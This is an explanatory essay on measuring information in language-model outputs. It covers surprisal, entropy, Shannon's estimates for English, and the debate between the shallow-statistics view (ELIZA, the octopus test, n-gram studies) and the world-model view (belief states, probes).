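# How much information language models use, and how much their outputs carry

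## How information is measured in text and in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for every word that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the prediction again, so the model can write at any length. A ten-word request, such as "Write a short history of the umbrella for school children", can return a thousand words of connected prose. The request seems far too short to determine all of that text. The rest might come from what the network acquired in training, from the random choices made along the way, or from a reader who finds more in the text than the process put there. Information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures messages in bits, can quantify some of this, though what it measures is narrower than people tend to expect.

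### From a prediction to a text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. English tokens mostly match words. Tokenizers split other languages more finely, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein. The context is all the text available to the model when it predicts the next token, including the prompt and its own earlier output. The model uses its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to turn the context into probabilities for the next token. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights, and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

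In the textbook's running example, the context is "so long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then picks a word at random, weighted by these probabilities. If it picks "all", that word is added to the context, and the model's next prediction gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. This repeats until the model produces an end marker. Earlier tokens are never revised, so any coherence in the finished text must come from the probabilities computed at each step.

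The temperature setting controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. The network computes a raw score z for each token, and the sampler makes each token's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. This is the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.58 and that of "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. At T = 2, they are 0.35 and 0.15. As T approaches zero, the sampler always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

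Greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text, as *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) notes, and high temperatures risk incoherence, so most systems exclude the least likely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities reach some total, such as 0.9. A lecture at the University of Washington, *Large Language Models*, compares methods on the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues with "the capital of France", nucleus sampling with a remark about architecture, and sampling from the full distribution with "accordion Tuesday gravel". The last example is exaggerated, but a long text gives unlikely tokens many chances to be drawn. Some vendors no longer let users change these settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores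 any temperature, nucleus or top-k value a user sends.

### Surprisal, entropy and code length

The measures come from Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory. On the first page of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) called the meaning of messages "irrelevant to the engineering problem". To transmit a message, an engineer needs to know which other messages the sender might have chosen and how probable each was.

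The information in a single outcome is its surprisal, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and one with probability 1 has 0 bits. The probabilities of successive tokens in a text multiply, so their surprisals add. The table below shows this calculation for the sentence "The kettle is boiling" with invented probabilities, once with no context and once after the question "What is that whistling in the kitchen?"

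| Token | Probability, no context | Bits | Probability after the question | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| kettle | 1/1,024 | 10 | 1/4 | 2 |
| is | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| boiling | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Whole sentence | 1/65,536 | 16 | 1/32 | 5 |

Entropy is the average surprisal of a source, with each outcome weighted by its probability p:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If the four candidates for the word after "so long and thanks for" were the only options, the entropy of the choice would be 1.75 bits. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would reduce it to 1.35 bits, and raising it to 2 would increase it to 1.93. The entropy of a choice among four options can range from zero, when one is certain, to 2 bits, when all are equally likely. Shannon also showed that when N is large, nearly all the N-symbol messages from a source with an entropy of H bits per symbol come from a set of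 about 2ᴴᴺ roughly equally probable messages. At one bit per letter, English would have about 2¹⁰⁰ typical passages of 100 letters, a tiny fraction of the roughly 2⁴⁷⁵ strings of that length that can be made from 26 letters and a space.

The conditional entropy of Y given X is the average uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known. Shannon proved that extra knowledge never increases this average, though a misleading context can still make a particular sentence more surprising. Mutual information is the entropy of Y minus the conditional entropy of Y given X, so it is also an average over all the pairs that might occur. For a single pair, the corresponding measure is the difference between two surprisals. In the table, the question about the whistling removes 11 of the 16 bits.

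All these definitions assume that the true probabilities are available, and for English nobody has them. Researchers use a model instead, and the model's surprisal on real text is a code length. With arithmetic coding, a sender and a receiver who share a model can transmit a text in almost exactly that many bits. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the source follows one distribution P and the model assumes another, Q, the average code length is the cross-entropy, −Σ P log₂ Q. It is never less than the entropy. For example, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If a model gives heads a probability of 1/8, heads takes 3 bits to encode and tails takes 0.19, for an average of about 1.6. The extra 0.6 bits are due to the model's incorrect probabilities.

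*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) uses mean code length as an upper bound on the entropy of real text. A short code length shows that a text is predictable, but a long one may mean either that the text is unpredictable or that the model predicts it poorly.

### Shannon's measurements of English

Shannon's 1948 paper contains, in effect, the first language models, built by hand. In the simplest, each character was equally likely to be any of 26 letters or a space, which produced strings like "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". The next version gave each letter its ordinary English frequency. In the two after that, each letter depended on the one before it, and then on the two before it. The后 second of these produced near-words such as "GROCID" and "DEMONSTURES". Shannon then switched to whole words, chosen first by frequency alone and then by how often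 each word follows the one before it. The last sample begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER".

To make the letter-pair sample, Shannon opened a book at random and copied down a letter. He opened it at another page, read on until that letter appeared, and copied the letter after it, then repeated the process with the new letter. This let him use the book instead of a table of probabilities. Shannon observed that each sample read plausibly over about twice the range used to construct it. For example, when he chose each word based only on the one before, he got plausible sequences of four or more words. He stopped at word pairs because the labour of the next step was "enormous". Predictors of this type, which rely only on counts of short sequences, are now called n-gram models.

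The same paper estimated the redundancy of English at roughly 50 per cent over stretches of about eight letters, meaning that the structure of the language determines about half of what a person writes. One method used for the estimate was to delete letters from a passage and see whether a person could restore them.

Letter counts could not capture the longer-range constraints of phrase and topic, so Shannon used human guesses in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), reasoning that anyone who speaks a language knows a great deal about its statistics. In the basic version of his guessing game, a subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, and the experimenter supplied the right letter after each wrong guess. One subject got 89 of 129 letters right, with the misses mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables. In another version, the subject kept guessing each letter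 until it was right, and the experimenter recorded the number of guesses. Of 102 symbols, the subject got 79 on the first guess and needed more than five guesses for only eight.

These guess counts contain all the information in the passage. Shannon imagined an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the list of counts, the twin could recover each letter by making the number of guesses listed for it. The list is mostly 1s, so it compresses well, and its entropy is an upper bound on the entropy of the text. The lower bound is the least uncertainty consistent with the subject's success rates at each guess, which occurs when all the possible letters at each point are equally likely.

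In the main experiment, Shannon had a subject guess letters in a hundred 15-letter samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, with frequency tables and a dictionary to consult. In a further test, the subject was given the preceding 100 letters and guessed the next one correctly on the first try 80 times in 100. The lower and upper bounds on entropy fell from 3.19 and 4.03 bits per letter with no preceding letters to 0.6 and 1.3 with 100. Shannon put the result at roughly one bit per letter, a redundancy of about 75 per cent.

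These figures are rough, because they come from small samples and the lower bound holds strictly only for an ideal guesser, though Shannon judged that human imperfection did not invalidate it. They have nonetheless held up. According to Scheibner and colleagues, the code lengths of current models fall within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters and keep shrinking as the context grows. Training a language model also essentially rewards skill at the guessing game.

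### Four meanings of "the information in the output"

People who ask how much information a model's answer contains may have any of four quantities in mind: what the prompt supplied, what random sampling added, what the weights store, or what a particular reader learns. The first two fit into a single sum. Hold the model fixed, and consider all the prompts X that people might send and all the outputs Y that might result. Then

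H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y|X)

The first term on the right is the mutual information between prompt and output, which cannot exceed the entropy of the prompts. The second is the uncertainty about the output that remains once the prompt is known, all of which comes from the sampler.

A ten-word English prompt has about 55 characters including spaces, or about 55 bits at Shannon's rate of roughly one bit per character. A thousand-word essay would hold about 5,500 bits at the same rate. If a model's prose were as unpredictable as a human writer's, the prompt would account for about one per cent of the essay's bits and random sampling for the rest. At temperature zero, sampling adds no information. Anyone with the same model could then regenerate the essay from the prompt, so for them it carries at most about 55 bits, whatever its length. Real systems lie somewhere between these two cases. One way to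 measure where is the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens a model is choosing among.

For a single text, Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, starts from the kettle calculation, in which the prompt's contribution is the surprisal of the output without the prompt minus its surprisal with it. Pass then extends the measure to models that reason before answering. The score can be negative, since a prompt may make the output less likely. It can also be much larger than the prompt, because one trigger word may lower the surprisal of a long output by hundreds of bits. This does not break the limit in the sum above, because Pass compares the prompted model with the same model given no prompt, which can be a poor approximation of the average over everything people ask.

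Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, divide the same difference by the output's total surprisal to get a percentage. They attributed 92.86 per cent of the output's information to the human in one real ChatGPT conversation, where the user wanted a text edited, and 16.14 per cent in a creative-writing request. They caution against equating this share with creativity or originality.

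Pass treats all the sampler's random choices in a run as one long binary number. The model's probabilities divide the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible outputs, and the number falls in the slice belonging to one of them. Identifying that slice takes at least as many binary digits as the output's surprisal in bits, and at most two more, so a sentence with 16 bits of surprisal takes 16 to 18 coin flips to select.

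High entropy does not indicate useful content. A hundred characters generated by Shannon's equal-probability process carry about 475 bits, nearly five times as much as a hundred characters of English, but a reader learns nothing from them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the modern examples of randomly generated passwords for software and a photograph of an animal with its pixels shuffled. Pass shows how random text can distort a count of how much information a prompt contributes. Suppose a model proves a conjecture unaided, and a user supplies a random string for it to copy out after the proof. The prompt is then credited with nearly every bit of the string, even though it contributed nothing to the mathematics.

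The sum leaves out the weights because it takes them as given, just as Shannon's twin takes the subject's knowledge of English as given. Yet the weights contribute most to the output. If someone asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model assigns high probabilities to "Charles" and then "Darwin". The answer carries almost no bits, although the name came from training rather than from the question or a lucky draw. To measure what training puts in the weights, Finzi and colleagues separate the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data from the part that stays unpredictable to that observer. They call the learnable part epiplexity, and estimate it roughly from how far, and for how long, a model's prediction error stays above its final level during training.

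Two readers can learn different amounts from the same text. The name Darwin is new to a child but not to a biologist, although the tokens and their surprisals are the same. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) therefore treats the interpretation of a text as a random variable separate from the prompt and the output. Prior knowledge can make very short messages sufficient. In the game of Twenty Questions, which Rinberg and colleagues use as their model, twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one object among a million because both players already know the objects. Computing power also matters. A short key fully determines the output of a strong pseudorandom generator, but the output looks like pure noise to any realistic observer without the key. For this reason, some researchers measure usable information, the part of the mutual information that a given class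 of predictors can extract.

Bit counts don't explain what in a model's weights makes a thousand words of its output coherent. One explanation is that the weights hold statistics about which words tend to occur together, and that fluent text requires nothing deeper. Another is that predicting text well enough forces a network to build a world model, an internal representation of a subject's states and rules that keeps working in new situations. A third is that the weights hold many partial patterns, each reliable over a limited range, which together can pass for general understanding.

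## The view that fluent output rests on shallow statistics

On the statistical view, a language model has learned which words go together but nothing about what they refer to. People who hold this view accept that the output reads well, but argue that short-range patterns explain more of this fluency than most people would guess, and that readers supply much of the meaning themselves. The point about readers is older than modern language models, and its standard illustration is ELIZA, a 1966 program that used no statistics.

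### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the program ELIZA to hold typed conversations in English. Its best-known script, or set of rules, imitated a psychotherapist who turns a patient's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum (1966) published the method in *ELIZA*, and one exchange is enough to show how it works.

If the user types "You are very helpful", the program looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords (the largest dictionary had about 50 entries). It finds "you" and swaps it for "I", which gives "I are very helpful". Then it tries the templates attached to that keyword, in order. The first requires the words "I remind you of", so it fails. The next requires "I are", with anything before and after, so it matches and isolates "very helpful". A rule attached to this template puts a stock phrase in front of those words, and the program prints "What makes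 you think I am very helpful". The next time the template matches, the program uses a different stock phrase.

Any other words in place of "very helpful" would have passed through in the same way. Some keywords outrank others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the program responds to "everybody" rather than "I" and asks who in particular the user has in mind. When it finds no keyword, it prints filler such as "Please go on" or returns to something the user typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user mentions a boyfriend near the start. Twelve remarks later the user types only "Bullies", which contains no keyword, and the program asks whether this has to do with "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". The program had saved the earlier sentence for such a case, though the reply reads like a therapist's insight. The transcript seems to be genuine. *ELIZA Reanimated*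 (2025) describes running the original code, found in Weizenbaum's archives, with a lightly corrected version of the 1966 script. The output followed the published conversation except in two places.

Weizenbaum had his program play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for the question. Users credited the program with knowledge and insight in the same way, and Weizenbaum called these assumptions "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". He also reported that some users were very hard to convince that they were not talking to a human.

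Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study how people interpret machines and never meant it as a chatbot. On this reading, the users were not especially gullible, because people interpret each other in the same way all the time and usually notice when they are wrong. Shrager also describes large language models as close relatives of ELIZA, with scripts compiled from web text instead of written by a person, and claims that they get as lost as ELIZA when a conversation changes direction. That last claim is no longer true.

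ELIZA shows that feeling understood is weak evidence of understanding, but it doesn't show that every fluent program is as simple. Weizenbaum did not think even ELIZA was entirely without content. Its rule for "everybody" relies on the hypothesis that someone who complains about everybody usually has a specific person in mind. His test of understanding was whether a program could draw valid conclusions from what a user told it. ELIZA could not, because it discarded nearly everything the user typed.

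### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, took the argument further, from what readers assume to what a model trained on text could ever learn. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They separate form, meaning the visible marks or audible sounds of language, from meaning, which they define as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

between expressions and communicative intents. Each pair (e, i) in M links an expression to something a speaker might use it to get across, and understanding means recovering i from e. The intents concern things outside language, such as a window that someone wants open. A model trained only to predict text sees the expressions and never the intents. Bender and Koller conclude that it has no way to learn the relation, however much text it gets.

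In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. Small talk goes well because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, but B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A is satisfied, but only because A supplies all of the reply's meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what A means.

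Bender and Koller also cite experimental evidence for this view from two studies of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Niven and Kao found that BERT did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. When they added versions of the questions with one part negated, so that the wording no longer predicted the answer, BERT's performance fell to chance. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another partly by how many words they share. On sentences designed so that this shortcut gives the wrong answer, it did significantly worse than chance. Bender and Koller also gave the bear message to GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

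One objection is that intents leave traces in form. People choose words to suit their purposes and surroundings, and Bender and Koller accept that whatever the octopus learned reflects what A and B meant. A definition of meaning can't settle how much a learner can infer about intents from the text they shape. The answer may vary from case to case, since working out from text how colour words relate to one another is a smaller task than working out what a speaker wants. Bender and Koller's argument also covers only systems trained purely on predicting text, while many current ones also learn from images and from feedback on their answers.

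The octopus story also implies that skill with form will stop being enough when a new problem calls for reasoning. This prediction has held up poorly. Language models now find mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line, without filling in gaps as A does for the octopus.

### Stochastic parrots

The view got its slogan from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues that is mostly about the social harms of large models. They grant that transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, write text that seems coherent over whole paragraphs, whereas n-gram models rarely used more than about five words of context. In their example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, continued an opening about a Russian mercenary group with questions and answers that gave the group's leader a detailed military career.

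"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" attributes the apparent coherence of a model's output to the way people communicate. Speakers have intentions, share background knowledge with their listeners and keep track of what the other person knows. Readers form a partial picture of a writer, even one they have never met, and use it to interpret the words. They do the same with a model's output, although the paper argues that it was produced without any intention or any picture of the world or the reader, so it places the coherence "in the eye of the beholder". It describes the model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine in its training data, and calls it a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means random.

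ELIZA supports the view's claim about readers. The separate claim that a model has no picture of the world is about what training put in the weights, and it doesn't follow from a lack of intentions. A weather simulation has no intentions, but it still models the weather. Settling the claim about models requires experiments, such as tests in an invented language that gives a model few familiar sequences to stitch together.

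Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper, has since narrowed the label. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, she wrote in a later blog post that "AI systems" do not count as stochastic parrots. She also defended the phrase as a guard against treating AI as human. The essay's author shares that worry but doubts that the phrase was originally meant to address it.

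### Why a short memory can predict well

Even a generous reader needs something to work with. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved that very simple statistics can go a long way. Take any source of symbols, and let I be the mutual information between everything it has produced so far and everything it will produce. Now compare two predictors. One knows the source perfectly and remembers the whole past. The other looks only at the last ℓ symbols and knows how often each possible next symbol follows them. On average, the predictor with the short memory needs at most

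I / ℓ

extra bits per symbol.

This follows from comparing two readers, one who has read everything so far and one who starts now. Over the next ℓ symbols, the first reader's total advantage in prediction equals the mutual information between the earlier text and those symbols, which cannot exceed I. The second reader's average disadvantage per symbol is therefore at most I/ℓ. If the source's statistics stay the same over time, the disadvantage never grows from one symbol to the next, so at the last of the ℓ symbols it is no larger than the average.

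For example, a hidden Markov model moves at random among unseen states and emits a symbol at each step. If it has 1,024 states, identifying the current one takes 10 bits. The past affects the future only through the current state, so I is at most 10 bits. A predictor that sees only the last 100 symbols therefore does at most 0.1 bits per symbol worse than one with perfect memory, and one that sees the last 1,000 does at most 0.01 bits per symbol worse.

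The bound does not depend on how far apart the related symbols are. For example, a source could endlessly repeat one random string of 1,024 binary digits, so that every digit depends on the one 1,024 places earlier. Yet the last 20 digits are nearly always enough to find the current position in the string, because the chance that they also match somewhere else is about one in a thousand.

The theorem supports the statistical view because it shows that a model can have a low average error without following a plot or an argument. Sharan and colleagues took it as a warning about using average error as a measure. They point out that a predictor that sees only short segments can score well, even though no single short segment contains the main message of a story. Suppose a detective novel of 100,000 tokens names the murderer once, and the clues make that name 10 bits more predictable. Ignoring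 every clue would raise a model's average error by only 0.0001 bits per token. Sharan and colleagues suggest scoring predictions at selected points instead, which is roughly what a question-answering test does.

A bigger problem with applying the theorem to real language models is that it assumes the predictor already knows the right frequencies for every window. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible windows of ten tokens. Llama 3.1's training text, at about 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, contains almost none of them. Sharan and colleagues also showed that, if a certain class of computational problems is hard, then for some sources no efficient method can predict well with much less data than the table of windows needs. Language models evidently need less, so language must have regularities that a table of exact windows misses and a network can use. It is also doubtful that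 I is small for language, since the code lengths that Scheibner and colleagues measured keep falling as the context grows.

### How closely word counts match a model's predictions

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) directly compared the predictions of trained transformers with n-gram counts, mainly using a 160-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each of Nguyen's rules looks at up to seven of the latest tokens and either keeps each one, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. For the context "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed exactly those words in the training stories. Another replaces "tired" with a wildcard, so it also counts what followed "the brown dog" and "the furry dog". A third drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog". With seven tokens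 there are 378 distinct rules.

For each token in stories the model had not seen, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's, then checked whether the rule and the model had the same most likely next token. In one story, the text so far ended with "Roxy loved to". The best rule matched a full stop, any one token and then "loved to". Both the rule and the model gave "play" the highest probability, though the story continued with "climb". Over about 22,000 tokens, the rule and the model agreed 78 per cent of the time, or 79 per cent with another measure of closeness. On Wikipedia the figure was 68 per cent. The table shows the TinyStories results, in per cent, by the number of context tokens a rule could use.

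| Rules available | 1 token | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, drop or wildcard, best rule for each token | 30.0 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 |
| Keep or drop, best rule for each token | 30.0 | 53.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| Unbroken run of latest tokens, best length for each token | 30.0 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| Longest run that occurs in the training data | 30.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 56.7 |

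Choosing the best rule for each token favours the rules, because the choice depends on already knowing the model's answer. The last two rows show how much this matters. Both use unbroken runs of recent tokens, but in the last row the length is chosen without using the model's answer, which lowers the agreement by nearly 9 points at seven tokens. The procedure that reaches 78 per cent could not write a story alone, because it needs the model to pick the rules. A program with only the counts would need a fixed policy like the one in the last row. Even at 78 per cent, the rules and the model differ about once every four or five tokens.

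Nguyen calls the result a description of the predictions, not an explanation, and thinks the best current models clearly go well beyond such rules. Writing a rhyming poem about mathematics, for example, takes more than matching the prompt's words against the training data. Nguyen speculates that rules about categories of words might still describe what these models do. Those rules would still be statistical, but a system that sorts words into the right categories for mathematics and verse is not obviously shallow.

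Transformers are also not especially good at learning n-gram models. According to *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024), a transformer can represent any n-gram model exactly. But when the researchers trained transformers on text from n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities, simple counting methods learned those probabilities better than the transformers did. If language models were essentially tables of counts, they should have excelled at this task.

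### Frequency, word sequences and similarity

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used three fixed quantities in place of hundreds of rules. They studied about 1,400 snapshots of models at different stages of training. Most were transformers, including several copies of GPT-2 and the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They also trained small models of two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. They tested the models on their own dataset, Natural Words in Context, which contains more than 150,000 words, each in a sentence from the web that none of the models had seen in training.

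They tried to predict the log-probability that a model gives each word from a weighted sum of how common the word is, its 5-gram probability (based on the four words before it), and its similarity to the context. They measured similarity by comparing the word's vector with the average vector of the preceding words. Word vectors are lists of numbers that place words close together if people use them in similar ways.

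The weighted sum fitted the models' predictions best early in training, when those predictions mostly follow word frequency. At that peak, it explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variance in log-probability from word to word, depending on the model. The fit then dropped sharply, most of all in the biggest Pythia models, although the three quantities still explained at least half of the variance. In the same phase, the bigger models began to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. The part of the predictions that simple statistics don't explain therefore grew as the models became more capable, and Michaelov and colleagues suggest that it reflects more complex cues.

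The half that simple statistics do explain can also be interpreted in more than one way. Real text is full of common words, familiar phrases and words that suit the topic, so any good predictor will favour them, including a person who understands a story perfectly. Michaelov and colleagues cite other researchers who have found neurons in language models that respond to particular n-grams, and circuits that predict a word from the one before it. These findings show that models do some n-gram prediction internally, but not that it accounts for most of what they do.

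People's eye movements fit simple word statistics even though people understand what they read, so such a fit is weak evidence of shallow processing. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) analysed how long 470 people looked at each word while reading short passages. The times tracked word frequency and word-pair statistics more closely than longer n-grams. Pythia models matched the times best at roughly the point in training when their predictions were most like those of n-gram models, and further training made the match worse. Michaelov and Levy suggest that the eyes move on, typically within a quarter of a second, before the brain has fully combined the word with the preceding text.

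Similarity to the context is a doubtful example of a shallow cue. Michaelov and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which BERT gave "pilot" a higher probability in the sentence "I want to become a ___" when researchers put the word "airplane" in front of it. A table of word sequences could hardly do this unless it had been built from almost the same text. The effect requires knowledge of which things go together, and the word vectors behind the similarity score contain much of that knowledge. Calling similarity shallow therefore assumes part of what proponents of the statistical view have to prove.

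### Tree-grams

One way to test whether short windows are enough is to build a model that sees only a short window and compare it with a transformer. Ordinary count tables are too sparse for this once the window grows beyond a few tokens. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) therefore built n-gram models that compute their probabilities from learned weights. These models, called tree-grams, turn each token into a vector and repeatedly merge neighbouring vectors up a tree. A second pass down the tree produces the prediction. Window length and model capacity have separate settings, so the researchers could vary one without changing the other.

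They trained tree-grams on 529 million tokens of TinyStories, with windows of up to 32 tokens. For comparison, they estimated the true uncertainty of the next token at each window length from the level at which several kinds of large neural model converge when restricted to the same window. Tree-grams reached this level up to a window of about eight tokens, including the predicted one, and did far better than the other n-gram methods. With longer windows, tree-grams fell behind deep transformers with the same context and the same number of parameters and training steps. The text that tree-grams generated improved as the window grew, from coherence among neighbouring words at three tokens to coherent sentences at 32.

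Das and colleagues caution that the gap at longer windows may exist only because nobody yet knows how to train tree-grams well. If better training closed it, short windows would look more powerful than they do now. That would be weaker evidence for the power of plain counts, because a tree-gram learns its own hidden features and combines them in layers, much as a transformer does. The experiment also used children's stories in simple English, and a window of 32 tokens covers only a sentence or two. In a thousand-word history of the umbrella, the dates and inventors have to stay consistent over a passage many times longer.

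## The view that prediction depends on an internal model of the subject

On the world-model view, the best way to predict a text is to represent what it describes. A language model that keeps dates and inventors consistent over a thousand words would therefore be doing something like keeping track of them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 interview that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality behind the tokens. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) made this idea precise enough to test on small transformers.

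### Tracking a hidden state

Their simplest example is a source that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random binary digit, and repeats this cycle forever. It has three hidden states, one for each step of the cycle. An observer sees only the digits and has to work out from them where the source is in its cycle. The best the observer can do is to hold a probability for each state and revise these probabilities after every digit. Such a set of probabilities is a belief state, η, and the rule for revising it after a token x is

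η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability that the source emits x while moving from the first to the second. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs sum to 1.

Suppose the observer starts by giving each state a probability of 1/3 and then sees a 1. The state that emits the fixed 0 can't have produced it. The state that emits the fixed 1 always produces a 1, and the random state does so half the time, so they contribute 1/3 and 1/6 to the probability of seeing a 1. Dividing each by the total of 1/2 gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 that these states produced the digit. The source has since moved on a step, so the observer gives a probability of 2/3 to a random digit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. The table continues the calculation for several short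 sequences.

| Digits seen | Fixed 0 next | Fixed 1 next | Random digit next | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After "10" and after "01", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who kept only this forecast would treat the two sequences as the same. If the next digit were 0, the observer could not tell what came after it, even though 1 always follows "100" and 0 always follows "010". According to Shai and colleagues, this is why training on the next token alone can push a network to retain information about the whole future.

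A recurrent network carries everything it retains about the past in a single internal state. A theorem shows that if such a network predicts as well as possible, its state must hold everything about the past that bears on the future. Transformers can look back at earlier tokens at every step, so for them the same claim is only a hypothesis. The short-memory theorem of Sharan and colleagues shows that a predictor can be good without tracking beliefs at all, so researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it does.

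### Belief states inside transformers

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on the output of two small hidden Markov models and searched for the belief states in the transformers' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. A transformer has a list of numbers for each position in the text, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to these numbers.

One source has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. An observer's belief about its current state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with each corner representing certainty about one state. Applying the updating rule to every possible sequence of letters produces points that form a fractal, a shape with similar structure at every scale. The transformer was trained only on the letters, but the researchers used linear regression to find a two-dimensional slice of its 64-dimensional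 residual stream in which the activations formed nearly the same fractal.

Regression on so many dimensions can produce spurious patterns, so they ran several checks. The fractal was still there when they fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the data and applied it to the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fit also improved gradually over training, so it didn't come from the network's architecture alone.

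The fractal is a weak test of the theory because, for this source, the probabilities of the next letter have nearly the same geometry as the beliefs. A network that represented only its next prediction could produce the same picture. The other source separates beliefs from predictions. It emits two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer can be in 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next digit. The distances between the transformer's representations of these states matched the distances between the beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the distances between the forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). The beliefs appeared only in the activations of all layers taken together.

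A follow-up project found the same geometry in recurrent networks. In another, a researcher set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted the two-random-digits source perfectly, and its beliefs did not have this linear form. A network can therefore predict perfectly without storing beliefs in a form that linear regression can find, although ordinary training seems to produce that form.

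These sources had three to five states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that a language has far more possible states than a residual stream has dimensions, so a real language model would have to compress its beliefs. They do not settle what information it would keep. They also only read the representations, without testing whether the network uses them.

### Probes and interventions

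The regression in these experiments is a kind of probe. To build a probe, researchers run many texts through a network, record its activations at some layer and label each recording with the true value of a feature, such as whether a square on a board is empty. They train a small classifier on most of the recordings and test it on the rest. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the activations, while a nonlinear probe has a hidden layer and can do more computation.

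A probe can accurately predict a feature even when the network doesn't compute or use that feature. A powerful probe may work out the feature itself from simpler information in the network, much as a chess player can reconstruct a position from a list of moves. A network may also carry information that it never uses.

To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers alter its activations so that the probe reads a different value, run the remaining layers, and check whether the output changes as the new value implies. Such an intervention tests cause and effect, so it provides stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, which only measures a correlation. However, the edit may put the network into a state that no real text would produce. Interventions are most convincing when a small edit leads to a specific change that the researchers predicted.

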